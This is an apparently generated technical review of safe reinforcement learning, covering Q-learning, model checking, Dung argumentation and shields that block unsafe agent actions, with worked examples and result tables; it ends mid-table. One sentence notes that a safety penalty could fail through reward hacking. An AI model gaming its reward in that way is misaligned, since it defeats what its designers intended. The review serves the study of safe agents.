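# Combining formal verification, argumentation and reinforcement learning in deployable agents

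## What each of the three methods does, and what a guarantee means

Reinforcement learning, formal verification and computational argumentation developed as separate branches of computer science. Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually comes to favour the actions that earn more. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system has a stated property. Computational argumentation determines which claims can be accepted when claims conflict. Researchers combine these methods because a learned agent can perform very well without any assurance that it will never do certain things, and a delivery robot among warehouse workers or a car in traffic needs both good performance and that assurance. Most of the resulting systems combine two of the three methods.

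### Learning from reward

The usual setting for reinforcement learning is a Markov decision process (MDP). *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), a doctoral thesis on agents that follow norms, defines an MDP by its set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and the reward for each step. For example, an action might leave the agent in the same state 95% of the time and move it to another state 5% of the time. What happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on the earlier history.

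A policy is the rule by which the agent picks its next action. To find a good one, many methods estimate Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a state is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. Q-learning, the classic algorithm, starts from arbitrary estimates and corrects one of them after every step:

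Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the state, a the action, r the reward, s′ the next state and α the learning rate. The maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in s′. Suppose a delivery robot estimates the value of turning left at a junction as 4. It turns left, collects a reward of 5 and reaches a state whose best action has an estimated value of 10. With γ = 0.9, the turn was worth 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14, which is 10 more than the estimate. With α = 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way towards 14, from 4 to 5.

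The estimates converge to the optimal values if the agent stores a separate value for every pair of state and action, keeps trying every action in every state, and shrinks α at a suitable pace. The second condition is awkward for safety because it requires the agent to keep trying dangerous actions. The first fails in any large problem, where a neural network has to replace the table of values. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) points out that the guarantees of learning theory no longer hold with a neural network.

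An optimal policy is optimal only on average. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 10 for each delivery and a penalty of 1,000 for hitting a person. A fast policy that hits someone once in 10,000 deliveries averages 9.9 per delivery. The learner will prefer it to a slower policy that never hits anyone but averages 9.8. A large enough penalty would reverse the ranking, but only if the agent experiences enough collisions in training to learn their effect on its reward.

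Ordinary testing does not reliably expose such failures either. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the rule of thumb that a tester needs at least 1/ε trials to be confident that a failure rate is below ε. If one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles, the manufacturer of a self-driving car has to drive at least 100 million test miles. The paper's simulated humanoid, trained for 300,000 episodes to stand without falling, still fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing would need about 330,000 episodes, more than the whole of training, for a 95% chance of seeing a single fall. Uesato and colleagues instead steered the tests towards starting positions where earlier, weaker versions of the agent had trouble, and found a fall after a median of 33 episodes. But even a targeted search that finds no failures does not prove that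 the agent is safe from starting positions nobody tried.

### Checking a property

A proof needs a precise statement of what counts as trouble. That statement starts from labels, which are true-or-false facts attached to states, such as "on the road" or "collision". Temporal logic combines labels into statements about whole sequences of states. In linear temporal logic, □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually", so □¬collision states that no collision ever happens. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two traffic lights. If g₁ means "the first light is green" and g₂ means "the second light is green", then □(¬g₁ ∨ ¬g₂) states that the lights are never both green at once. Both formulas are safety properties, which state that something bad never happens. A formula such as ◇delivered states that something good eventually happens.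 Both kinds of property matter because a robot that never leaves its charging dock may satisfy every safety property.

A model checker takes a model of the system and a formula, and searches for a run of the model that breaks the formula. It translates the negation of the formula into an automaton, a machine that accepts exactly the forbidden runs. It then pairs the model's states with the automaton's states and searches the combined graph for a forbidden run that the model can produce. If such a run exists, the checker outputs it as a counterexample. Otherwise, the formula holds for every run of the model.

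Wongpiromsarn and colleagues report that the checker found a fault in an early version of the software for Alice, a driverless car that the California Institute of Technology built for a US defence agency's race. The software did not always respond to emergency-stop commands. It read the latest command only at the start of each cycle, so if a "pause" arrived mid-cycle and a "run" came right after it, the software missed the "pause" and the car kept going. A road test would have revealed the fault only if commands happened to arrive with that timing. The engineers changed the software to queue every command.

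Each component added to a model multiplies the number of states, and the automaton can grow exponentially with the length of the formula. This growth, called the state explosion problem, is the main reason why verification is done on simplified models.

In an MDP, it is often impossible to guarantee that an agent never reaches a bad state, because most actions have some small chance of going wrong. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) therefore defines safety as a limit on the probability of reaching a bad state from the starting state, say 0.01. A model checker computes the smallest and largest values of this probability across all policies.

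In a small example, the robot can take a shortcut, which ends in a collision 5% of the time and at the goal otherwise. It can also take a detour, which ends in a collision 0.2% of the time, returns the robot to its starting point 10% of the time, and otherwise reaches the goal. If the robot always takes the detour, its collision probability p satisfies p = 0.002 + 0.1p, so p is about 0.0022. This is the minimum over all policies, and always taking the shortcut gives the maximum, 0.05. With a threshold of 0.01, some policies are safe and others are not, so somebody has to check or constrain the particular policy the robot has learned. Once the policy is fixed, there is a single collision probability to compute. That probability covers only one run from the start, so a robot that makes 100 independent runs at a risk of 0.01 each has a 63% chance of at least one collision.

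Mature tools such as PRISM and Storm do these calculations (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025). The same paper, *Probabilistic Model Checking*, cites an analysis of the Bluetooth protocol that used models with more than ten billion states. That was feasible because the protocol, unlike a street, is highly regular. For models too large to solve, statistical model checking simulates many runs and reports an estimate with an error margin. This scales better but reintroduces the difficulty with rare events.

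### Deciding which rule applies

A model checker takes its specification as given, but rules written for people are seldom ready to be used as one. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues cite two official handbooks for drivers in Singapore. One suggests a gap of one metre when passing a parked vehicle, and the other prohibits crossing a solid double white line. A car that must pass a badly parked van in a narrow lane will break one of these rules. A model checker can prove that no way of passing satisfies both rules, but it can't determine which one the car should break.

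Deontic logic, the logic of duties, supplies a vocabulary for such rules. A norm is an obligation, a prohibition or a permission, and it may have a condition, as in "do not stop, if on the road". It may also have exceptions, such as a permission to stop when a police officer signals. In Alcaraz's terms, the prohibition is active whenever the car is on the road, and the officer's signal defeats it, so stopping on the road is a violation only if there is no signal. Alcaraz notes that another tradition would still count stopping at the signal as a violation, because it holds that a permission does not cancel a duty. The choice between these views changes the number of violations a learning agent learns from.

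Some norms define what a fact counts as, rather than directing anyone's behavior. For example, leaving a shop with an unpaid item counts as theft unless the person manages the shop. These norms turn raw observations into the labels that appear in the other norms.

Argumentation keeps the reasons separate and computes their joint effect. An engineer could instead write the exceptions into a temporal-logic formula, such as "always, if the car stops on the road, an officer is signalling", but would have to rewrite the formula when someone found an exception to the exception. *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) introduced argumentation frameworks, which consist of a set of arguments and a record of which argument attacks which. The calculation does not use the content of the arguments.

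Take three arguments about the car:

- A: The car must not stop here, because it is on the road.
- B: A police officer is signalling the car to stop.
- C: The officer's signal is for the opposite lane.

C attacks B, and B attacks A. An argument is acceptable with respect to a set of arguments if the set attacks all of that argument's attackers. The procedure starts with the empty set, with respect to which only C is acceptable, since nothing attacks it. With respect to {C}, A is acceptable too, because C attacks A's only attacker. Another round adds nothing to {A, C}, so the procedure stops. {A, C} is the grounded extension, the unique and most cautious set of accepted arguments, and the prohibition on stopping stands. Without C, the grounded extension would be {B}, so the exception would hold and the car could stop. The running time grows only polynomially with the number of arguments.

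The grounded extension is cautious, so it is empty when two arguments attack each other and nothing else affects them. If the Singapore rules enter a framework as two such arguments, the car gets no answer until someone adds a reason for preferring one rule. Dung also defined less cautious notions of acceptance, which would return two answers here, one for each rule.

Somebody also has to supply the arguments. Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin, in *Abstract Argumentation Frameworks and Their Semantics*, divide argument-based reasoning into building the arguments and attacks from a body of knowledge, deciding which arguments to accept, and drawing conclusions from the accepted arguments. Dung's theory covers only the middle step, and they warn against treating it as self-sufficient. If nobody thought of the signal for the opposite lane, the grounded extension will be wrong even if it is computed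 correctly.

Reinforcement learning finds behaviour that earns reward in an environment too uncertain to plan for by hand. Formal verification checks behaviour against a fixed property. Argumentation determines which rule applies in the current state, but does not by itself make the agent obey that rule. It is also the least developed of the three in practice. In *Argumentation and Machine Learning*, Rago, Čyras and colleagues (2024) found that work on argumentation with reinforcement learning relies mostly on simulations of simple environments, and they criticised the field for an apparent lack of implementations.

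### What a guarantee covers

Every guarantee in this field is conditional. The agent satisfies the property if the model covers what the real system can do, the specification expresses what people want, and the labels are true of the states. The proof shows that the property follows from these assumptions, but not that the assumptions hold.

The guarantee depends mostly on the condition the model must meet. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey with experiments, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) allow a model to be much cruder than reality, provided that it includes everything relevant to safety that the real system might do. Where no such model exists, they hold that provable safety is not available. Delgrange gives an example of a learned model that falls short. A warehouse robot has trained mostly in the main corridor, and its model predicts that a rarely visited shortcut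 is safe, but the shortcut has forklift traffic that never appeared in the data. Alice's engineers faced a milder form of the same kind of condition. They could verify their design only after assuming, among other things, that every stop command eventually arrives.

Specifications can be narrower than they sound. Krasowski and colleagues observe that practitioners often weaken "safe" to "legally safe", which leaves out collisions that other road users cause and the agent cannot prevent. That is sensible for a car, but a passenger who hears "provably safe" may not realize that those collisions are excluded. Labels can also be wrong. If a car's camera misses a pedestrian, the car can satisfy "never drive at a pedestrian" in its model while driving at one on the street.

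Some guarantees depend on something the agent has to learn. *ProSh* (2025) presents a training method that blocks risky actions without being given a model in advance. Its safety guarantee during training depends on the accuracy of a backup critic, which is a learned estimate of risk. The theory covers deterministic environments. Safety early in training, before the critic is accurate, remains future work.

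Guarantees also differ in when they apply. A guarantee that holds during training has to constrain the agent while it is still exploring, usually with a shield, a component that replaces unsafe actions before they take effect. A robot that learns on a real factory floor needs this kind of guarantee. For an agent that learns in simulation, a crash in training does no damage, so it can be enough to verify the finished policy, for instance with a certificate, a function whose checked properties prove the policy safe. That proof covers only the policy that was checked. Further training invalidates it, and a change in the environment may too, which is why Delgrange calls the train-then-verify approach brittle for agents that must keep adapting. Krasowski and colleagues reserve the term "provably safe" for methods with hard guarantees in both training and operation. By their account, most research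 on safe reinforcement learning offers hard guarantees in neither phase and treats safety as a soft constraint that the agent learns to respect over time.

The last difference is between certainty and probability, and "probability" can mean two easily confused things. A model checker that returns 0.0022 for the detour has computed the risk exactly, based on the chance events described in its model. A tester who watches 300 runs without a failure can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. The confidence level is needed because the sample may, by luck, contain no failures even if the true rate is higher. A method that learns its model from data and then verifies it can give both a bound on the probability of harm and a separate probability that the bound is wrong.

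## Shields that block unsafe actions

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) showed how to compute a shield automatically from a safety specification in temporal logic and a coarse model of the environment. The shield is computed before training starts and stays between the agent and the environment during and after training.

The shield checks only the agent's actions, not how the agent chose them, so the same shield can work with a small table of Q-values or a deep neural network. It combines formal verification with reinforcement learning but does not use argumentation. Engineers fix the specification in advance, and if a rule has an exception they did not write down, the shield enforces the rule anyway.

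### Computing the safe states

It is not enough to block the actions that lead straight to a bad state. A car heading for a cliff has to brake long before the edge. A check that looked only one step ahead would block the last action before the fall, when every other action leads over the edge too. The procedure therefore works backwards from the bad states:

1. Build a safety model that lists the states, the actions, and every state that might follow each action. Only the possibility of a transition matters here, not its probability.
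2. Remove the bad states.
3. Remove every state in which each available action might lead to a state already removed.
4. Repeat step 3 until a pass removes nothing.
5. In each remaining state, allow exactly those actions whose possible next states all remain.

Suppose a delivery robot works in a yard with an icy patch. The model has six states, and the sixth, Crash, is unsafe.

| State | Action | Possible next states | Result |
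|---|---|---|---|
| Dock | wait | Dock | allowed |
| Dock | drive out | Yard | allowed |
| Yard | turn back | Dock | allowed |
| Yard | take the long way | Gate | allowed |
| Yard | take the short cut | Ramp | blocked |
| Gate | deliver | Dock | allowed |
| Gate | hurry | Yard or Ice | blocked |
| Ramp | brake | Yard or Ice | state removed |
| Ramp | accelerate | Ice | state removed |
| Ice | brake | Gate or Crash | state removed |
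| Ice | steer | Yard or Crash | state removed |

The first pass removes Crash. On the ice, both actions might end in a crash, so the next pass removes Ice. On the ramp, both actions might put the robot on the ice, so the pass after that removes Ramp. A further pass removes nothing, which leaves Dock, Yard and Gate. The shield blocks the short cut even though a crash is two more actions away.

Each check covers one state and one action, but together the checks protect the whole run. Every remaining state has at least one allowed action, because step 3 removed those without one. Every allowed action leads to a remaining state, whatever happens. A robot that starts in a remaining state therefore stays in remaining states, none of which are bad, for any number of steps.

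The shield also doesn't change any policy that is already safe, meaning one with zero probability of reaching a bad state. The shield blocks an action only if that action might lead to a removed state. Every action from Ice has some chance of causing a crash, and every action from Ramp has some chance of leading to Ice and therefore to a crash. The same reasoning applies to any number of removal rounds, so every policy has a positive probability of reaching a bad state from a removed state. A policy that takes a blocked action in a state it can reach is therefore not safe.

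Alshiekh and colleagues call these two properties correctness and minimum interference, and prove that both hold relative to the model. If the model includes events that never happen in reality, the shield is stricter than necessary but no less safe.

Specifications that refer to the past need a larger model, in which each state also records the relevant history. One of the paper's examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to one litre per second flows out, and between one and two litres per second flow in while a valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. Combining the water level with the timing of the valve gives a model of 602 states, and computing the shield takes less than a second. The shield prevents the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres, because from 94 litres,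 three seconds of maximum inflow with no outflow would fill the tank. This limit follows from the capacity, the flow rates and the three-second rule, and is not itself written in the specification.

### Offering a list or correcting a choice

A shield can act before or after the agent decides. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from. A post-posed shield checks the agent's chosen action and replaces it with a safe one if it is unsafe. It works even with a finished policy that wasn't designed for a shield. It can also accept a ranking of several actions and execute the highest-ranked safe one.

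Krasowski and colleagues classify the methods by how they handle unsafe actions. *Masking* lets the agent choose only from safe actions. *Replacement* swaps an unsafe action for a safe one that is drawn at random or supplied by a backup controller. *Projection* swaps it for the safe action closest to the original. Suppose a car can steer between −30 and 30 degrees, only angles between −10 and 10 are currently safe, and the agent proposes 12. Projection gives 10. Replacement gives a random angle in the safe range or whatever the backup controller prescribes. Masking a continuous range requires a way to confine the agent's output to safe values. The paper does this by scaling the full range down to the safe one, which turns 12 into 4 but also turns 6, which was already safe, into 2. This scaling works only if both ranges are boxes with the same centre.

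Any of these methods keeps the agent safe if the set of safe actions is right, but they affect learning differently. After a correction, the agent sees the result of an action it did not propose. It can credit the result to its own proposal, credit it to the action that the shield executed, or add a penalty for the unsafe proposal. If it credits its own proposal without a penalty, it may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, since the shield always replaces them with safe ones. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore keep the shield on after training. They do so even with the penalty, because it does not guarantee that the final policy avoids unsafe actions.

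In their experiments, shielding often sped up learning. A simulated car with a shield learned to drive around a block without ever crashing, while the unshielded version learned more slowly and was still crashing at the end of the simulation. In the water tank, all agents found an optimal policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, a shield that made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out left the score unchanged. Shielded agents probably learned faster because they had fewer actions to explore.

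Krasowski and colleagues compared the three methods on a simulated pendulum and on a harder task, in which a drone moving in a vertical plane must hover at a target position despite random disturbances. The drone's position and speed vary continuously, so no procedure can check every state. The researchers instead computed a region where some available action can always keep the drone inside, as long as the disturbance stays within a fixed bound. All three methods used the same region, so differences in the results come from how each one handles actions.

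The table gives the drone's mean reward over 30 test episodes, for agents that credited results to their own proposed actions without a penalty. Values closer to zero are better. PPO and TD3 are standard learning algorithms, and discrete PPO chooses from a fixed list of actions.

| Algorithm | No shield | Violation rate without shield | Random replacement | Projection | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
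| PPO, continuous | −0.86 | 0.94 | −0.39 | −0.31 | −0.43 |
| PPO, discrete | −0.11 | 0.00 | −0.13 | −0.34 | −0.25 |
| TD3 | −0.90 | 0.95 | −0.19 | −0.25 | −0.16 |

None of the shielded agents committed a violation. Replacement earned the most reward during training, averaged over five algorithms. With TD3, masking earned slightly more, but the difference was smaller than the spread between episodes. The unshielded discrete PPO agent also happened to commit no violations in these 30 episodes, and it earned as much reward as any shielded version.

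Replacement also intervened less than projection. With SAC, another standard algorithm, the shield changed 5% of the agent's actions under replacement and 52% under projection. This is partly because projection moves an unsafe action only to the edge of the safe set, which often leaves the drone few safe actions at the next step. After a few unsafe proposals in a row, it can have hardly any. Projection also needed its own fallback because small numerical errors made its optimization problem unsolvable.

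What the agent learned from mattered about as much as the choice of method. With random replacement, penalizing continuous PPO for unsafe proposals raised its reward from −0.39 to −0.28 and reduced the share of actions the shield changed from 23% to 10%. Crediting results to the executed actions instead lowered the reward to −0.43 and raised that share to 86%. PPO is designed to learn from actions chosen by its current policy, and a random replacement is not one of them. Krasowski and colleagues recommend the penalty where possible, and crediting the executed action only with algorithms that can learn from another policy's data. They warn that a penalty may need tuning in other environments and could fail through reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward in a way its designers did not intend.

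They base their advice on how much each method has to compute. Masking needs the whole set of safe actions, so with a fixed list of actions, the computation grows in proportion to the length of the list. Replacement with a backup controller needs only one safe action, which may be all that a fast system has time to find. Projection makes sense mainly when engineers already have a suitable mathematical description of the safe set. The comparison covers two stabilization tasks, a narrow basis for a general ranking, and they ask for comparisons on more complex tasks.

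### Allowing a small risk

The classical shield treats a one-in-a-million chance of a crash the same as a certain crash. If every action carries some risk, the removal procedure deletes every state and leaves the robot with no permitted actions. A shield can instead accept a limited probability of reaching a bad state, as with the thresholds in the previous section, but Heck and colleagues show that it then loses many of the classical shield's advantages.

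The older approach is the δ-shield. It compares two numbers. The first is the lowest crash probability that any policy can achieve from the current state. The second is the lowest crash probability that remains achievable once the agent has taken the proposed action. The shield allows the action if

δ × (lowest risk after the action) ≤ (lowest risk in the state),

where δ is a number between 0 and 1 that an engineer has to choose. With δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest alternative.

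The problem appears in one of the paper's examples, where a robot has to pass three crossings. At each of the first two, it can wait safely or rush, with a 10% risk of crashing. The third has an unavoidable 10% risk. The lowest possible risk for the whole trip is therefore 0.1. Rushing once raises it to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, and rushing twice raises it to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.19 = 0.271. If the threshold is 0.2, the robot may rush once but not twice.

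At each of the first two crossings, the δ-shield compares a risk of 0.19 for rushing with 0.1 for waiting. With δ = 0.5, it allows the robot to rush both times, because 0.5 × 0.19 = 0.095 is below 0.1. The total risk is then 0.271, which exceeds the threshold of 0.2. With δ = 0.6, the product is 0.114, so the shield blocks rushing both times, although rushing once would have been acceptable. No other value of δ helps, because the comparison is the same at both crossings. The shield's rule includes neither the risks already taken nor the threshold.

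The rule can also be too strict. When the safest action has no risk, the right-hand side is zero, so for any δ above zero the shield blocks every action with any risk. An additive variant avoids this by limiting the difference between the two risks instead of their ratio, but it offers no overall guarantee either.

### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

The crossings suggest that a shield should track the risk already taken. That helps, but Heck and colleagues prove that even a shield with a complete record of the current run cannot always match the classical shield, which makes every policy safe and leaves every safe policy untouched. For any threshold strictly between 0 and 1, there is a small MDP in which no shield does both.

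In the proof, a robot starts at a fork and is sent left or right at random, with equal probability. On either side, it can take a careful action, which never causes a crash, or a reckless one, which always does. The threshold is 0.5.

| Policy | Crash probability | Safe? |
|---|---|---|
| careful on both sides | 0 | yes |
| reckless on the left only | 0.5 | yes |
| reckless on the right only | 0.5 | yes |
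| reckless on both sides | 1 | no |

Suppose the robot is on the left and proposes the reckless action. Whether the shield blocks or allows it, the shield has to interfere with a safe policy. If it blocks the action, it interferes with the policy that is reckless only on the left, which is safe. If it allows the action, it must block the reckless action on the right, because otherwise the policy that is reckless on both sides would certainly crash. Blocking on the right interferes with the policy that is reckless only on the right, which is also safe.

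The crash probability depends on both branches, but each run shows only one. If the robot goes left, the run doesn't show what its policy would have done on the right. The classical shield can still judge each branch separately because its threshold is zero, so a crash on either branch exceeds it.

For other thresholds, the proof adds another random step before the fork. If the threshold is 0.1, for example, this step can cause a crash with probability 0.05, lead to the fork with probability 0.1, and otherwise end the run safely. If p is the crash probability at the fork, the total crash probability is 0.05 + 0.1p, which is at most 0.1 exactly when p is at most 0.5. The argument about the fork then applies as before.

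The theorem covers shields that must work for any policy. An engineer who can inspect one finished policy can instead compute its crash probability across both branches, as in the previous section, and accept or reject the whole policy.

### Shields with weaker guarantees

A shield for probabilistic safety has to assume something about the branches that the current run did not take. Heck and colleagues define an *optimistic* shield, which assumes the best case, and a *pessimistic* shield, which assumes the worst.

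The optimistic shield starts with a budget equal to the threshold minus the lowest achievable risk. At the three crossings, that is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. Each choice uses the amount by which it raises the lowest achievable risk, multiplied by the probability of having reached that point. Rushing at the first crossing uses 0.19 − 0.1 = 0.09, which is within the budget. Rushing at the second would use another 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081, but only 0.01 remains, so the shield blocks it. The robot rushes once, and its total risk is 0.19.

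The pessimistic shield starts from the highest possible risk, here 0.271, and requires the robot to first lower it by at least 0.071 to meet the threshold of 0.2. Rushing at the first crossing would not lower it, so the shield makes the robot wait. Waiting lowers the highest possible risk by 0.081, to 0.19, so the shield then lets the robot rush at the second crossing. The total risk is again 0.19.

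Both shields do well at the crossings because a robot that has not crashed has only one path to follow. They behave differently at the fork. The optimistic shield starts with a budget of 0.5 and calculates how much an action on one side uses as if the robot would have been careful on the other. A reckless action on the left uses exactly 0.5, so the shield allows it. The same calculation allows the reckless action on the right, so the shield permits a policy that is reckless on both sides and always crashes. The pessimistic shield calculates as if the robot would have been reckless on the other side, so it blocks the reckless action on both.

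In general, the optimistic shield never interferes with a safe policy, but its safety guarantee is weak. It guarantees only that, for any single run, some safe policy could have made the same choices. The pessimistic shield makes every policy safe, but it may block a choice whenever the choices so far would also fit some unsafe policy. In the experiments, the pessimistic shield was about as strict as the classical shield.

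A shield between these two could allow the reckless action on the left of the fork and block it on the right, or do the reverse. It could also divide the risk by letting a randomizing policy be reckless with probability up to p on the left and up to 1 − p on the right. The total risk is then at most 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5. Heck and colleagues call a safe shield *saturated* if it cannot allow any further policy without becoming unsafe. They prove that every MDP with at least one safe policy has a saturated shield. Usually there are many, and because all of them are safe, someone has to choose which risks are worth taking or let the choice depend on how the agent behaves.

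The paper's *offline* construction takes the second approach. It starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then goes through a log of the agent's past behaviour. Each entry consists of a history, meaning everything that happened up to that point, and the choice the agent then made. For each entry, the procedure computes the highest crash probability that any policy could reach if the shield also allowed that choice. It adds the choice only if that probability stays within the threshold, so every intermediate shield is safe.

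The order of the log matters because a useless risk early on can use up the allowance for a useful one later. If the reckless action on the left comes first, the procedure adds it and later has to reject the one on the right. One suggested fix is to filter out unhelpful choices before they reach the procedure.

The *online* construction needs no log. The agent starts under the strictest shield, and after each episode the procedure tries to allow the choices that the shield blocked. Acceptable choices become available only in the next episode, because allowing them immediately would be unsafe. At the fork, going left would make the reckless action there available, and likewise for going right. A policy that is reckless on both sides would then crash on its first run, whichever way it went. Keeping the shield fixed during each episode prevents this.

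### How much the shields allow and what they cost

Heck and colleagues tested the shields on a slippery corridor with a pit, a system that manages a device's battery power, and a small and a large drone-delivery task. The models range from 15 states to about 87,000. The table gives the results for agents trained to maximize reward without regard to safety, with a threshold of 0.2. In each pair, the first number is the probability of reaching a bad state and the second is the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed. The memoryless shield uses the offline construction but ignores history, so whether it allows a choice depends only on the current state.

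| Task | No shield | Classical | Additive δ | Online | Offline | Memoryless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.125 | 0 / 2% | 0.125 / 74% | 0.125 / 94% | 0.125 / 97% | 0.125 / 74% |
| Power management | 0.479 | 0 / 77% | 0.479 / 100% | 0.062 / 87% | 0.097 / 91% | 0.155 / 92% |
| Small drone task | 0.240 | 0 / 21% | 0.240 / 100% | 0.160 / 54% | 0.200 / 66% | 0.054 / 24% |
| Large drone task | 0.912 | 0 / 16% | 0.139 / 92% | 0.197 / 73% | 0.200 / 74% | 0 / 16% |

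In the corridor, the classical shield, which allows no risk, blocked 98% of the choices of an agent that was already within the threshold. The additive δ-shield let every action through in two of the four tasks and broke the threshold in both. In the large drone task it stayed within the threshold and allowed more actions than any of the safe shields, but its rule does not guarantee that outcome. The online and offline shields stayed within the threshold in every task and allowed far more actions than the classical shield. Building the shield during operation caused only a small loss.

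These gains depend on a fairly generous threshold. With the threshold lowered to 0.05, the offline shield allowed 2% in the corridor, the same as the classical shield. In the large drone task it allowed 26%, compared with 16% for the classical shield.

The gains also depend on the agent repeating its behaviour, because the online and offline shields recognize a choice only if they have stored the history that led to it. The researchers built the offline shields from a million steps of each agent's behaviour. For an agent that moved at random in the small drone task, this data brought no gain. The offline shield allowed 72% of choices, the same as the classical shield, probably because a random agent seldom follows the same long path twice. The memoryless shield, which needs to recognize only the current state, allowed 81% for the same agent at a threshold of 0.2. For most of the agents trained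 to maximize reward, the offline shield came close to its final permissiveness after only about 40,000 steps.

Storing histories takes memory. In the small drone task, the online shield added 432 megabytes to the simulator and the offline shield 229, compared with about 2 for the classical shield. No shield added more than 500 megabytes. Memory use depended more on the number of stored histories than on the size of the model, and both constructed shields used less memory in the large drone task than in the small one. In power management, dropping the history cut memory from 391 to 27 megabytes and made the shield slightly more permissive, but in the small drone task it cut the share of allowed choices from 66% to 24%.

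Speed was less of a constraint. On one processor core, the online shield handled about 700 decisions per second in the small drone task, including simulation time, while the classical shield handled 2,700. Longer episodes slow the online shield because the histories grow, but with 200-step episodes a decision still took less than four milliseconds on average.

All of these probabilistic shields need the exact transition probabilities of the MDP, whereas the classical shield needs only a list of possible transitions. Heck and colleagues suggest that their constructions could also work with a learned model if it has a formal guarantee of accuracy.

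## Shields for environments whose dynamics are unknown

Engineers can often list the possible outcomes of an action, such as a delivery robot slipping on wet concrete, but they seldom know how likely each one is. A shield that allows a limited risk therefore has to estimate these probabilities from data. Collecting data about a dangerous action usually means taking it, so a guarantee that starts only after data collection doesn't cover the most dangerous period.

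Like the shields in the previous section, these methods combine formal verification with reinforcement learning and do not use argumentation.

### Estimating probabilities from samples

Suppose a robot tries an action n times in the same state and slips in a fraction p̂ of the trials. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far p̂ is likely to be from the true probability p. For independent trials,

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²).

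Setting the right-hand side equal to δ, the accepted chance of error, and solving for t gives

t = √( ln(2/δ) / 2n ).

With n = 1,000 samples and 99% confidence (δ = 0.01), t = √(5.30 / 2,000), or about 0.05. If the robot slipped in 10% of the trials, the true rate is between about 5% and 15%. Halving the margin takes four times as many samples, and a margin of 0.005 takes about 100,000.

The guarantee holds only if the intervals for all the model's probabilities are right at once. The chance that at least one interval is wrong is at most the sum of their separate error chances. For 99% confidence in 1,000 probabilities together, each interval can have an error chance of 0.00001. This widens the margin only from 0.05 to 0.08, because δ appears inside a logarithm. The bigger problem is that every action in every state needs its own samples. With 1,000 states and four actions, collecting 1,000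 samples for each state-action pair takes four million samples.

Hoeffding's inequality also gives loose bounds for rare events. The robot's detour in the first section ends in a collision 0.2% of the time. After two collisions in 1,000 trials, the inequality gives an upper limit of 5.3% on the true rate, which would make the detour worse than the shortcut. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the exact distribution of the number of collisions, gives an upper limit of about 0.9%.

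### Guarding against the worst case

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses Clopper–Pearson intervals to build a robust MDP, in which each action has a set of possible transition probabilities instead of exact ones. If the interval for the probability of a crash runs from 10% to 30% and the limit is 20%, a robust shield treats the risk as 30% and blocks the action.

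The procedure has four steps:

1. Sample every action in every state and compute the intervals.
2. For each state, compute the lowest risk of a violation that the agent can guarantee, assuming the most harmful probabilities within the intervals.
3. Give the agent a violation budget equal to the accepted risk for the whole run.
4. At each step, have the agent choose an action and assign a budget to each possible next state. Allow the choice only if every budget covers the lowest risk from step 2 and the average budget, under the most harmful probabilities, does not exceed the current one.

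The budgets come from Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, ProbShield, requires exact probabilities.

Sampling alone cannot prove that an outcome is impossible, even if it never occurs in the data. An engineer therefore has to supply either the list of possible transitions or a minimum probability for any transition that exists. If the minimum is 0.01, for example, enough samples can show that the observed outcomes account for more than 99% of the probability, so no other outcome is possible.

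The researchers tested the shield on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pacman, with up to 20,000 samples per state and action and an overall confidence of 95%. With too few samples, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the safety threshold. When a shield could be built, it met the threshold in the tests, and its reward rose with the number of samples until it came close to that of a shield with exact probabilities. A shield that used the estimates without intervals often earned high rewards but frequently failed to meet the threshold at small and moderate sample sizes. Each safety measurement used only 15 episodes, so the proof is stronger evidence of safety than the measurements.

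This guarantee applies only once the agent begins to learn under the finished shield. It does not cover data collection, which samples every action in every state of a simulator, including the dangerous ones. The guarantee holds in the real world only if the simulator's probabilities are right.

### How the shield can be both safe and optimal

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their shield is optimal and sound, meaning that every policy it allows is safe. This does not contradict the theorem that no shield for probabilistic safety can be both safe and fully permissive, because the two papers define a shield differently.

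Heck and colleagues define a shield as a function that takes the history of the run and the agent's proposed choice, and returns the choice to execute. A shield is fully permissive if it leaves every safe policy unchanged. In the robust version, the agent must also declare its budgets. The shield is optimal if, for every safe policy, some policy that obeys the budget rule earns at least as much reward, apart from a small error that depends on how precisely step 2 was computed.

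The fork from the previous section shows the difference. Chance sends the robot left or right with equal probability, a reckless action on either side always causes a crash, and the threshold is 0.5. Before the robot reaches the fork, its agent has to declare a budget for each side:

| Policy | Budget left | Budget right | Average | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reckless on the left only | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | yes |
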